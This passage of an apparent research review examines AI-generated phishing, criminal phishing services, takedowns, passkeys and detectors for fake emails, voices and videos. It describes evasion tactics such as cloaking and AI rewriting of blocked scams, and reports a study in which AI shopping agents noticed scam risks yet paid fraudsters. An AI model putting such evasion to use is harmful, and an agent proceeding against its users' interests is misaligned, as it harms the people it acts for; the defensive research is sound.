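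Certificates are more useful for choosing which sites to crawl, as in the trials of Phishpedia, PhishLang and PhishLLM. Domain age is also more useful to a crawler than to a browser, which has too little time to look it up.

Nearly half the phishing scans in *PhiShark2026* (15,086) were of pages published under a free hosting service's domain. For these pages, the domain's age, mail settings and servers describe the hosting provider. Çolhak and colleagues rightly leave these signals out for such pages, but a detector then has little to use except the page itself. EvilTokens also relied on hosting services that its targets already trusted.

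Passkeys are not affected, because a fake bank page on a reputable platform is still not on the bank's domain.

### How quickly defenders remove phishing sites

Some defenders try to remove the site by reporting it to the hosting company or to the registrar, the company that sold the domain. Two studies from 2025 give very different impressions of how well this works. One, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, covers 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. On average, domains disappeared from the registries' records 11.5 days after a blocklist had included them. Domains that closely imitated a brand's address lasted 23 days. Since the average campaign in the study by Oest and colleagues lasted 21 hours, removal after 11.5 days would protect almost nobody.

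*INFERMAL* (2025) reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. These domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average and never for more than 17 hours, while domains it did not report stayed up for 61 minutes. The paper suggests that its reports added nothing because registrars already subscribe to lists of abusive domains, or because somebody else had reported the same ones.

The two figures are hard to compare. A page can go offline long before its domain leaves the registry's records, so 11.5 days overstates how long victims are at risk. The 70-minute figure may understate it if the count starts only when someone has identified the domain as malicious, since victims may have been arriving for hours by then.

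Acting against a whole campaign could save more time than removing sites one by one. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that uses a single phishing address to generate rules for finding the rest of the campaign. In the median case, the rules covered all the known addresses. They flagged addresses a median of 192.8 hours, or about eight days, before experts at Japan's computer emergency centre verified them. The system also found 77,391 addresses outside the original data, and at least one security engine on VirusTotal later flagged 80.5 per cent of those.

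Requiring only one engine out of 90 to flag an address is a low standard of proof. The other 15,070 addresses could be phishing pages that every engine missed or legitimate pages that the rules wrongly included. The eight-day lead also depends on how quickly the experts worked. Still, the method targets something a language model doesn't change, because a criminal who generates a thousand different pages still has to host them somewhere.

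Criminals can move to other domain endings. Freenom, a company that gave away domains on endings such as .tk, stopped doing so in early 2023. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found that phishing domains on Freenom's endings fell from 10,931 in 2022 to 52 in 2024, while those on .cn rose from 764 in the second half of 2021 to 7,060 in the first ten months of 2024. The increase on .cn is smaller than the drop at Freenom, but phishing also grew on other cheap endings, such as .top.

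Something similar happened when Microsoft went after the services behind the sites. Microsoft (2025) seized 338 websites belonging to the phishing service RaccoonO365 in September 2025, and took 330 domains from Tycoon 2FA in March 2026. Microsoft notes that some criminals had moved to Tycoon 2FA after earlier seizures. In June, Security Point Break (2026) quoted research that listed Tycoon 2FA among five kits offering device-code phishing, so either the service had survived the seizure or somebody was still using its name.

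The seizures do hurt the services phishers rely on. Microsoft reports that RedVDS, which rented computers to phishers, lost more than 95 per cent of its infrastructure after a seizure in January. Tycoon 2FA's operator had become so wary that Microsoft's investigators couldn't buy access without a trusted intermediary, and that wariness also turns away customers. But EvilTokens ran for seven months before Microsoft seized 50 of its websites and the police in London arrested two men.

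### Passwords that remain beside the passkey

Passkeys are now common. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, estimates that 5 billion are in use. For its report *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), a polling company surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries. Three-quarters had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts, and 49 per cent said they used passkeys most of the time or whenever possible.

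Records of actual logins show less use. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* that, among users of the password manager Dashlane, passkeys accounted for 28 per cent of logins to Google, 18 per cent to PayPal, 17 per cent to Amazon and 8 per cent to eBay in the year to June 2026. People who install a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the shares for everyone could well be lower. In an index that the FIDO Alliance compiled from nine large companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, 93 per cent of accounts could have a passkey and 36 per cent did.

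Even these figures overstate the protection, because if an account accepts both a passkey and a password, a criminal can use a fake page to ask for the password. A customer who always uses a passkey might find the request odd, but the passkey can't stop them from typing the password in. Protection depends on the share of accounts that accept nothing a criminal can phish, which none of these sources reports. Few companies have gone that far with their customers. Muncaster mentions one, LY Corporation, which has set a deadline of spring 2027 for users of Yahoo Japan to adopt passkeys.

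Employers could remove passwords more easily, since they decide how their staff log in. But in the FIDO Alliance's survey of 1,400 organisations, 57 per cent still relied mainly on a password, with or without a one-time code or an app. Thirty per cent relied mainly on passkeys, and 12 per cent on smart cards or certificates. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another survey, in which 43 per cent of security professionals logged in to work with passwords.

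An organisation that removes passwords still has to let people back in when they lose a device. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 89 per cent of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access, but that doesn't mean they could refuse an impostor who claims to have lost a phone. Of the confident organisations, 40 per cent relied partly on a manager or colleague to vouch for the employee, which a criminal who impersonates the employee well enough might exploit. Registering a second device in advance is safer, and 41 per cent named that method. The survey did not measure how often criminals get in through recovery, so it's hard to say how much of the protection is lost that way.

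### Fraud that needs no login

Passkeys protect accounts, but many phishing pages don't involve logging in to one. A text message about an unpaid delivery charge, for example, may lead to a page that asks only for a name, an address and a card number. The customer has no account with the parcel service, so a passkey can't help.

Such pages may be a large part of the problem. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* ranks the United States Postal Service second among impersonated brands, with 41,691 domains, behind Facebook with 66,700. Criminals had registered 90 per cent of the postal domains for the purpose. The study doesn't record what the pages asked for, but most people have little reason to log in to a postal service, so many of the pages probably asked for card or personal details. Domain-based defences did better here than for Microsoft, with a median time from registration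 to blocklisting of 1.4 days, compared with 440 days for domains that imitated Microsoft. A page-reading detector could also help if it counts requests for card numbers as credential requests.

Other frauds need neither a login nor a page. The law firm Stewarts describes payment diversion as the most common use of RedVDS. The criminals gained access to a company's email, watched it until a payment was due, then diverted the money. Microsoft puts the reported losses from scams that used RedVDS at 40 million dollars and believes the real figure is much higher. A passkey on the company's mailbox might have kept the criminals out. But it can't protect a customer who receives a false invoice from that mailbox, because the sender's address is correct and the customer never logs in to anything.

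## Where the views part, and what the live web shows

The views in the previous sections are partly compatible. Somebody who recommends passkeys can still accept that page detectors help people who use passwords. Ji and colleagues found both that generated pages escape a logo detector and that the pages resemble one another. The remaining disagreements are about facts:

- whether generation changes the features that detectors measure;
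- whether a fake page can leave out its brand claim and still persuade people;
- whether generated pages are common enough for laboratory results about them to matter.

The answer about features depends on the detector. Badly redrawn logos defeat detectors that compare pages with real brands. For detectors that look for repeats of earlier fakes, the dispute is about how long the patterns in a model's output last, and whether a detector could use them without flagging the many legitimate sites that people build with the same models.

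Researchers have not settled whether a page without a brand can persuade many people, since the participants in *PhishGen* judged resemblance rather than deciding whether to log in. In live attacks, criminals sometimes avoid the problem by using two pages. The first only offers a document to view, and the second shows the brand and the password box.

Evidence of how common AI-generated phishing pages are has to come from live attacks rather than experiments, and most of it comes from companies that sell protection against phishing.

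### AI inside phishing services

Security companies use the term phishing as a service (PhaaS) for the business of renting out phishing pages, hosting and tools. Several of these services now advertise AI features, but in the cases researchers have described, the AI mostly writes messages.

The phishing kit BlueKit appeared on a cybercrime forum in April 2026. Researchers at the security company Varonis obtained access and described it in *Meet Bluekit* (2026). As with other phishing kits, customers chose a brand from more than 40 ready-made templates. A separate AI assistant offered several models, including GPT-4.1, which made the most convincing pages in *PhishGen*. Varonis could use only the default, a version of Llama with its refusals removed. When the researchers asked for a complete campaign against an executive, the assistant returned an outline full of placeholders, with text that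 still needed editing.

At that point, Varonis had not found BlueKit in a live campaign. By June the security company Netcraft had, and its *Bluekit Phishing-as-a-Service* reports about 70 hostnames in one week. APWG's total for the second quarter averages about 82,000 phishing sites a week, so BlueKit probably accounted for only about one in 1,200. The comparison is rough because the two organisations collect data differently and Netcraft can't have found every BlueKit site.

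The catalogue has grown quickly. CloudSEK's *BlueKit Phishing as a Service (PhaaS)* lists 87 kits, three of them for testing. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) lists 97 brands in 176 variants by September. The list includes iQ Credit Union, a small target of the kind that short reference lists leave out, so a criminal can already imitate a credit union without having a model write the page. CloudSEK says the AI features "likely" help with writing messages, translation and settings.

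BlueKit's developer may have used a model to write some of the templates, which would help explain the growth. But many customers would then put the same generated page online, and a detector could match the copies as it does with any other kit. The operators call their pages "pixel-perfect". If they are, their logos should match the ones a logo detector has stored, which would make the pages easier to catch than most of those in *PhishGen*.

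Athena StealthRoute uses AI differently. The email security company Abnormal AI first identified the service's infrastructure in a campaign in August 2026, according to *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026). It then counted about 89,700 messages with the service's distinctive link pattern, sent to around 2,280 organisations in the United States and Europe in the six months to 9 October, or about 39 per organisation.

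Athena StealthRoute has an "AI Studio" with six functions. Five produce lures and supporting material, and the sixth writes harmless-looking decoy pages, which the service's cloaking can show to security scanners while sending victims elsewhere. Other criminal services supply the part that steals the login. Attackers have clearly used Athena StealthRoute, but Maundrill does not say how many of the 89,700 messages involved its AI functions.

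Better similarity matching can't help a crawler that receives a decoy page. Abnormal AI recommends looking at link structure, shared servers and matching code in the criminals' control panels. This supports the view that much of the defence belongs outside the page.

*New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that uses AI to rewrite scam emails when spam filters block them and removes patterns typical of machine writing. The kit works on emails, not web pages, but if criminals will pay to remove signs of AI authorship from their emails, they will probably do the same for pages once detectors rely on such signs.

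Criminals may also be using weaker models than researchers can use. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that criminals generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI, which is consistent with BlueKit's default model. The models without refusals in *PhishGen* made poor pages, so live pages from similar models may be poor too. But criminals who use a commercial website builder get a capable model for little or no money.

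### Fakes made with website builders

Okta's observations are better evidence that criminals use AI-generated login pages. Okta saw criminals use v0, a Vercel tool that turns a written description into a working web page, to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including one of Okta's customers. Its researchers were able to reproduce the result.

Okta also found copies of the imitated companies' logos on Vercel's servers. These criminals apparently added logo files to generated pages, a case that *PhishGen* excluded and that a logo detector should handle well. Domain age would not help detect these pages, because Vercel's domain is old and reputable.

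Unit 42 found two phishing pages from May 2025 that criminals had made with another AI website builder. One offered a free coupon and the other gift cards. Neither asked for a password, but both linked to sites that did. Unit 42 judged the attacks it had seen on such builders to be fairly crude and unlikely to fool most people, though it expected the attacks to improve.

The researchers also gave a builder one sentence about their own company. In five to ten seconds, it produced a plausible site for a security company, with several pages of convincing text. The site didn't have the design of the company's real one, so a visual detector would have had little to match. They didn't publish the site.

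Unit 42 also divided the phishing that misused AI services by type of service. Website generators accounted for about 40 per cent, writing assistants for 30 per cent and chatbots for 11 per cent. These shares cover all phishing that misused the services, whether or not AI wrote the pages. Criminals mainly used the writing assistants as free hosting for pages that announced a new document and had a button leading to, for example, a fake Microsoft login. Unit 42 saw no clear sign that AI had written these pages.

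The same caution applies to newer reports. In June 2026, *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) reported that the security company Kaspersky had found criminals misusing Tencent's EdgeOne Pages, a platform for creating and hosting web applications. Kaspersky had earlier described attacks that used applications generated by the builder Bubble. However, a person may still have written and uploaded a phishing page that is hosted on a platform with an AI builder.

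Counting pages on free hosting doesn't give a reliable upper limit either. Netcraft reported that one in eight phishing addresses used free hosting (Udinmwen, 2026, *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026*), but in the *PhiShark2026* collection nearly half did. The share depends heavily on which collection of phishing pages one counts, and a criminal can put a generated page on any server.

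### Pages that the browser puts together

A criminal can also deliver a page in pieces, so that the complete fake exists only in the victim's browser. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'phishing pages'* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda found in September 2026. The email appeared to come from the document-signing service DocuSign, and the link passed through genuine Microsoft services. The browser then created the fake page in the computer's memory, at a temporary address that worked only on that computer.

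Adding such an address to a blocklist is no use, because nobody else will ever visit it. Barracuda says the method removes many of the signs that security teams rely on. But it doesn't change what the customer sees, so a detector inside the browser can still compare the finished page with real brands. The temporary address also includes the domain of the site that created it, which the detector can check against the brand's. Detection is harder on a company's network, because the page never crosses the network in its final form.

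None of this requires a language model, and neither does making a different page for each victim. Mascellino (2026), in *LogoKit Phishing Kit Screenshots Victim Sites in Real Time*, reports that LogoKit, a kit that criminals use in real campaigns, now builds each victim's page from live screenshots of the target's real website. Because the pages differ, matching one to another would be difficult, but each should closely resemble the genuine site. A reference-based detector could still miss the page if the target is a small company that is not on its list.

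In January 2026, Unit 42 had a language model write part of a phishing page at each visit. When a visitor opened an apparently harmless page, the page requested code from a model provider, and the browser used that code to display a fake login page. The researchers based the fake on a LogoKit page. The code differed between visits but did the same job, and after some refinement it worked in most attempts.

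This was a proof of concept, and Unit 42 doesn't report seeing it in attacks. IT Pro's article describes only the demonstration, although its headline, *Hackers are using LLMs to generate malicious JavaScript in real time*, suggests otherwise. The model also wrote only scripts for an existing design. Judging by the times in *PhishGen*, writing a whole page while a visitor waits would usually take too long.

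The demonstration is a bigger problem for detectors that compare code than for those that compare images, since the model varied the code but kept the design the same. Unit 42 recommends analysing what a page does as it runs in the browser, and suggests that employers restrict access to AI services they haven't approved. The company Unit 42 belongs to sells a browser that does this analysis, so it has an interest in the first recommendation. The reasoning is still sound, because the whole page exists only in the browser.

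Unit 42 also reports that 36 per cent of the malicious pages it detects each day assemble some of their code as they run. The figure covers malicious pages of every kind in one company's data, and conventional scripts can also assemble code this way. Defenders therefore already need to examine running pages, whether or not a model writes them.

Criminals have also used AI to disguise code before an attack. Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes one such phishing campaign, which Microsoft still detected.

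### Phishing volume and the share of generated pages

If AI generation had made phishing much cheaper, phishing might have risen sharply, but sources differ on whether it has. APWG received reports of 425,808 phishing sites in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023, when there were 597,789. But its total for 2025 was only slightly above that for 2024, according to APWG (2026). The count in Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which combines reports from several feeds, more than doubled in a year.

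| Count of phishing attacks | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APWG, 2024 and 2025 | 3.76 million | 3.8 million | +1% |
| APWG, second quarters of 2025 and 2026 | 1,130,393 | 1,069,681 | −5% |
| Cybercrime Information Center, years to April 2025 and April 2026 | 1,963,390 | 4,251,720 | +117% |
| Cybercrime Information Center, February–April and May–July 2026 | 1,028,332 | 1,450,117 | +41% |

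APWG describes its total for the first quarter of 2026 as the highest since the third quarter of 2025. This seems to be a mistake, because the third-quarter total was lower, at 892,494 sites. The last higher total was in the second quarter of 2025.

The doubling in the Cybercrime Information Center's figures may partly reflect better collection, since it received 87 per cent more reports over the same period. APWG's count is probably too low, because some reports never reach it. Vendors' figures add little, because they depend on which customers the company has and how well it detects phishing. Poireault (2026), in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*, reports that the email security company Proofpoint's phishing detections grew 4.5-fold in Europe in a year and 1.5-fold worldwide. Microsoft saw a sharp rise in phishing emails at the end of the third quarter.

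Nor would these totals show greater variety. APWG counts sites, so one that generated a new page for every visitor would still count once.

The number of imitated brands might be a better sign, because cheaper pages should make small targets more worthwhile, but this evidence is mixed too. APWG's monthly count of brands rose from 467 in April to 552 in June, and its member Crane Authentication reports that criminals are imitating many organisations for the first time, especially telecoms companies. But the Cybercrime Information Center counted 1,598 brands from May to July, 12 fewer than in the previous three months, although attacks rose by 41 per cent. APWG says criminals are creating new "templates" for lesser-known targets, which suggests kits more than pages written for a single victim.

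Conventional phishing services are still important. Netcraft reports in *Inside the Lighthouse and Lucid PhaaS Campaigns Targeting 316 Global Brands* that 13.5 per cent of the phishing hostnames it detected in June 2025 ran on services it tracked. Tycoon 2FA's peak share of the attempts Microsoft blocked was far higher, mainly because Netcraft counts sites while Microsoft counts attempts, and one service can send many messages.

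Phishing services also recover after disruptions. Microsoft found that Tycoon 2FA changed its hosting and domains after the March seizure and regained some of its capacity. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a service that kept operating after a Google-led disruption. A criminal who can still rent a working kit has less reason to generate pages with AI.

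None of these counts records whether a person or a model wrote each page, so they provide no sound estimate of the share of generated pages. Running a detector for machine-written code over a phishing feed would not be enough to supply one. Let *s* be the true share of generated pages, *d* the share of generated pages that the detector recognises and *f* the share of other pages that it wrongly labels as generated. The share that it labels as generated is then

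*a* = *ds* + *f*(1 − *s*), so *s* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

The detector in the SemEval contest recognised 94 per cent of machine-written code in unfamiliar settings and mislabelled 24 per cent of human code. At those rates, it would label 24 per cent of a phishing feed as generated even if none of the pages were. If it labelled 30 per cent, the true share would be about 9 per cent. But if it mislabelled 20 per cent of human-written phishing kits instead of 24, the same result would imply a true share of about 14 per cent, and at 28 per cent it would imply 3 per cent. Researchers would therefore need a fairly precise error rate for real kits, and kits that developers wrote with an AI assistant would not fit clearly into either group.

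Generated pages would noticeably change the overall detection rate only if they made up a substantial share of phishing pages. In *PhishGen*, Phishpedia caught 53.1 per cent of the kits and 15.5 per cent of the generated pages. At those rates on live pages, its overall rate would fall to about 49 per cent if a tenth of phishing pages were generated, and to about 34 per cent if half were. The fall would be smaller if criminals preferred the models that copy logos well or added genuine logo files, as the criminals using v0 seem to have done.

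Criminals do use generated pages, but the observed cases don't show that such pages are common. Much of the reported AI use involves messages, decoys and hosting. The laboratory results are therefore better read as a warning about what detectors might face than as a description of most phishing today.

### Defences already in browsers and filters

Browser makers have started to run AI models on the user's own computer, where cloaking is of little use. In May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would use Gemini Nano, a small language model, to detect tech-support scams for users who had turned on enhanced protection. These scam pages claim that the computer has a fault and urge the visitor to call a number. The model identifies the page's likely purpose, and Chrome sends the result to Safe Browsing, the Google service that decides whether to warn the user.

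Microsoft Edge has a blocker for pages that fill the screen with false alarms of this kind. Its model also runs on the user's computer, but it compares the screen with examples of earlier scams, whereas Chrome's model tries to identify the page's purpose. Both features started with tech-support scams, so neither announcement shows how well the browsers recognise a generated login page.

Safe Browsing's enhanced mode missed more than half of the imitation phishing pages on the first visit in Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's independent test. Browser makers can update their models at any time, so results like these soon become outdated.

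Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity Software Fails to Detect Fifth of Brower-Based Phishing Attacks*, reports that conventional address filters failed to detect one in five of the phishing links that users clicked. The figure comes from Menlo Security, which sells browser protection to companies, and is based on millions of browser sessions at its corporate customers between January and March 2026.

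We can't conclude from this that the filters catch 80 per cent of all phishing, because Menlo counted only links that users had opened, and other defences had presumably removed many of the easier cases by then. Menlo could also count only the phishing it recognised itself, so the true share of misses may be higher. Address filters don't look at the page, so the figure doesn't measure how well similarity matching works.

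Any test on a fixed set of pages will probably overstate protection against services that respond to detection. According to CloudSEK, BlueKit monitors whether Safe Browsing has flagged its pages, and its operators keep adjusting the service to avoid detection. Criminals may find it even easier to test their pages against a model that runs on every user's computer, because they can run it too. Researchers evaded an earlier Chrome classifier after enough queries. AI generation could make replacement pages cheaper to produce, so its first effect on deployed detectors may be that blocked pages return sooner in another form.

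## What follows for other deception produced at scale by AI

A phishing page that returns in a new form an hour after a browser blocks it gets past only the defences that rely on having seen it before. PhishSim is one of these because it compares a page's code with known fakes. A reference-based detector instead checks a page's claim to belong to a brand against an authoritative record of that brand's domains. Passkeys make stolen information useless, since nothing a visitor types into a fake page will open an account that accepts only passkeys.

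Easy variation does the most harm to detection that matches new fakes against known ones. Suppose a defender has to see a fake once before blocking the other copies. If *n* people receive the same version, blocking can protect at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of them. That is 99.9 per cent for a page with 1,000 visitors and zero for a page written for one visitor. But if every version carries traces of the model that wrote it, one victim's fake can help to protect the next victim, even if each version is unique.

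Varying a lookalike page affects a record check only while the detector is working out what the page claims to be. A badly redrawn logo can stop Phishpedia from recognising PayPal, but once a detector identifies the brand, every version fails the domain check. Variation doesn't affect passkeys. Emails, cloned voices, videos and scams that target AI agents can help test whether this pattern holds outside web pages.

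### Personalised phishing email

In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI-written emails persuade people to click. They recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. The control group received a generic spam message. Another group received an email written by human experts that offered a place in a research project. For the other two groups, an AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote a personal email. The researchers could correct the emails for one of these groups but not the other.

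The click rates were 12 per cent for the control message, 54 per cent for both the experts' email and the AI's emails, and 56 per cent for the AI's emails with human corrections. The AI clearly did better than generic spam. Whether it equalled the experts is less certain, because with so few people the true rate for its emails could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent. A formatting error also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72 per cent of the people who received those clicked, compared with about 38 per cent of the other 13. The experiment counted only clicks, not how many people would have gone on to enter a password.

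For similarity matching, the cost of producing each email matters more than the exact click rate. Researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI system produced one for about four cents. Each recipient gets a different text, so a filter has no earlier copy to compare it with.

Heiding and colleagues also tested language models as detectors on 363 phishing emails, 301 of them written by models, and 18 legitimate emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails, including every one written by a model. The ten it missed were ordinary phishing emails from public collections. GPT-4o flagged only 15 per cent of the AI-written emails from the click experiment. Both models date from 2024, so the gap between them is weak evidence about current models.

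Claude raised no false alarms, but 18 emails are far too few to establish a false positive rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of legitimate mail would raise no false alarms in a sample that size about one time in twenty. The AI-written emails also came from one set of instructions, so they may have shared a structure that made them easier to recognise.

Claude often mentioned the sender's address when explaining its suspicions, and the address was also what most often made the human recipients suspicious. Rewriting the text doesn't change the address, so this part of the detection resembles a record check and should still work when the wording is easy to vary. This detection fails when a criminal writes from a hacked mailbox, as in the payment frauds linked to RedVDS.

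### The gap in research on generated text

In *SoK: Large Language Model-Generated Textual Phishing Campaigns*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies from 2018 to June 2025 on AI-written phishing messages, leaving out web pages. They list about twice as many studies of generating phishing text as of detecting it. Detectors often did very well on messages from a single source, but much worse on messages from other generators, on other subjects or in other languages.

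About 60 per cent of the detection datasets were private or impossible to reproduce, and around 40 per cent of the studies didn't clearly explain where their legitimate emails came from or how they were prepared. This makes the false positive rates hard to interpret. Chen, Wu and colleagues also found that systems designed to recognise harmful intent often flag legitimate messages.

Some detectors identify AI authorship rather than deception. One had an F-score of 0.98 at distinguishing emails written by the model Vicuna-13B from emails written by people. Many honest people now write with AI, so a mail filter built this way would flag their emails too.

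### Voices from unfamiliar generators

Cloned-voice detectors offer a cleaner test of matching, because researchers can change the speaker and the generator separately. The usual measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings. A detector that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50 per cent.

In *TwinShift*, Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors on fakes from one voice generator, F5-TTS, then tested them on fakes from F5-TTS and another generator, HierSpeech++, with familiar and unfamiliar speakers.

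| Fakes in the test | Average equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Same generator, same speakers | 1.0% |
| Same generator, new speakers | 5.2% |
| New generator, same speakers | 39.6% |
| New generator, new speakers | 54.8% |

These detectors coped with most of the variation a criminal would produce by cloning a thousand people's voices with one tool. Changing the tool weakened them far more. Cloning many voices is easy, but it does little on its own to help a criminal avoid detection, at least while defenders have samples from the criminal's generator.

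The size of the drop depends on the generators involved. In a larger test with six generators, detectors trained on MeloTTS had error rates of only 1 to 4 per cent on fakes from ParlerTTS. Detectors trained on OZSpeech, whose fakes were among the hardest to detect, had error rates above 90 per cent on MeloTTS, so they rated most of the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. The sets also contained different real recordings, so the generators may not explain all of the difference.

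Detectors also perform far worse on fakes from social media. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected real and fake recordings of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms. Of the 11 detectors they tested, nine had equal error rates below 8 per cent on a standard laboratory test. On the new collection, all 11 had rates between 40 and 50 per cent. Changing the training data for one detector cut its rate from 49 to 28 per cent, which is still too high to be useful for screening calls.

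Commercial detectors appear to do much better. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* ranks detectors on 4,524 English clips, half of them fakes from about 25 generators, and keeps the correct answers secret. In May 2026, two of eight systems reached 95 per cent accuracy, and by October, 13 of 28 had. Most of the rest were detectors that anyone can download, nine of which scored between 48 and 63 per cent. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh blame outdated training data in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). They work for the company at the top of the ranking, but their explanation fits the results of Hong and colleagues.

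Academic detectors can also do well. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, set up a leaderboard with 14 test sets and found that many systems had high error rates on material unlike their training data. But *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.45 per cent on the same leaderboard for a detector with a common design and a new training method. So matching can work against varied fakes if the training data stay current.

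False alarms would still limit what a bank's call centre could do with such a detector. If one call in 10,000 used a cloned voice, Neural Defend's system, which wrongly flagged about 0.1 per cent of genuine clips, would raise about ten false alarms for each clone it caught. Pindrop's system, the lowest-ranked of the 13 above 95 per cent, wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent and would raise about 640 false alarms per clone. Telephone networks also compress speech, and Selvarajan and colleagues note that Podonos has prepared telephone versions of its clips but not yet published results for them.

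### Videos of events that never happened

Video detectors show the same weakness. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events, and had nine video generators invent a continuation from the first frame of each clip. On earlier test sets, seven existing detectors had ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real video 68 to 99 per cent of the time. On the new videos, the detectors averaged 44 to 57 per cent, depending on the generator, which is about the same as guessing.

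With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of real videos, the detectors caught on average only 2.8 to 7.5 per cent of the fakes, depending on the generator. A program that flagged 5 per cent of videos at random would catch 5 per cent of the fakes. In a simulation of how videos spread on social media, the detection rate of language models trained specially for this task fell from 46 to 1.4 per cent.

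*EA-Swin* (2026) reports 97.4 per cent average accuracy on generators absent from its detector's training data, but in its own test. Liang and colleagues didn't include that detector among the seven they tested, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Those seven ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real video 51 per cent of the time when the generator started from a real frame, and only 33 per cent of the time when it worked from a description alone, so the real frame doesn't explain their poor results. Starting from a real frame did make fakes harder for the specially trained language models to detect, lowering their detection rate from 70.5 to 42.7 per cent.

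### Calling back on a known number

Someone who gets a call in a relative's voice asking for money can hang up and call the number already saved in their phone. This is a record check, because the saved number identifies the relative as a registered domain identifies a brand. It works equally well however convincing the voice clone is and however new the generator that made it. Businesses can do the same when an email says a supplier has changed its bank account. Several of the language models that Heiding and colleagues tested also recommended verifying suspicious requests through a second channel.

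The number used to call back has to come from somewhere the caller can't influence. A number in the suspicious message is no more reliable than the message, and a criminal who has taken over the relative's phone account will answer the call. The caller may also explain the missing record by saying that the relative's phone is broken. Calling back also takes effort while the caller is pressing for a quick decision. None of the studies of voice detectors measured how often people call back, so they don't show whether it prevents more fraud than a good detector would.

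An institution can also limit what a scammer can do with a cloned voice. If a bank doesn't accept a voice as proof of identity, a scammer can't use a clone to get into a customer's account, but can still use one to persuade the customer to send money.

### AI agents that browse and buy

AI agents now shop and manage accounts for people, so a scam may need to deceive only a program. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from reports and archives, covering fake shops, investment schemes, rental deposits and credential phishing. They gave agents ordinary tasks on these sites, such as booking a rental, and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final harmful step, for example by paying. Agents based on six language models were deceived in 11 to 35 per cent of cases. On 53 legitimate sites built in the same way, the agents completed at least 94 per cent of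 the tasks.

The agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. They went ahead in 28 per cent of the scams that asked for a payment but in only 2 per cent of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The table groups the scams by how they work, so the figures don't exactly match the split between money and secrets.

| Kind of fraud | Agents deceived |
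|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 34% |
| Goods that never arrive | 31% |
| Subscription traps | 26% |
| Malicious downloads | 8% |
| Credential phishing | 7% |

An agent on a fake login page can notice that the domain is wrong or that it should not hand over a password. But a fraudulent shop uses its own domain and asks for the same things as a legitimate shop. The agents also made little use of web addresses. Hiding the addresses hardly changed the results, and only 3.2 per cent of the warnings relied on the address alone. When Wu and colleagues allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

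Failure to recognise the scams only partly explains why the agents were deceived. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents correctly identified 97 per cent of the scam sites, including 95 per cent of those that had deceived them. In 45 per cent of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private individual and then paid it. Most agents that voiced a concern and still went ahead cited the user's request, as though asking for a rental meant accepting any terms the site imposed.

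A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points, while agents' task completion rate on legitimate sites fell by 3 percentage points. That is a small loss, but legitimate sites vastly outnumber scams, so it could still annoy many users. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that developers have agents check the terms of a transaction before the final step. An ordinary program could do this by comparing the payee, the price and any extra fees with the user's instructions, however the website presents them.

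The deception rates are hard to apply to the open web. Wu and colleagues made sure each site showed a warning sign before the final step, and had to add one to about half of them, so real scams may be harder to spot. But most of the models were smaller and cheaper, and stronger models may do better. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who fall for fake shops too.

### Claims without an official record

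A record check needs a record that the fraudster can't alter and a claim specific enough to look up. Phishing pages are easier to check this way than other deceptions, because they have to name an organisation and that organisation has registered domains.

| Deception | Record that could expose it | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | The brand's genuine domains | A passkey |
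| Email with a supplier's "new" bank account | Account details and phone number already on file | A delay before the first payment to a new account |
| Call in a relative's voice | The relative's saved phone number | The same delay |
| Shop that never delivers | Complaints from earlier customers, if there are any | Holding the payment until the goods arrive |
| Video of an invented disaster | Reports from people at the place, often only later | Little, once people have believed it |

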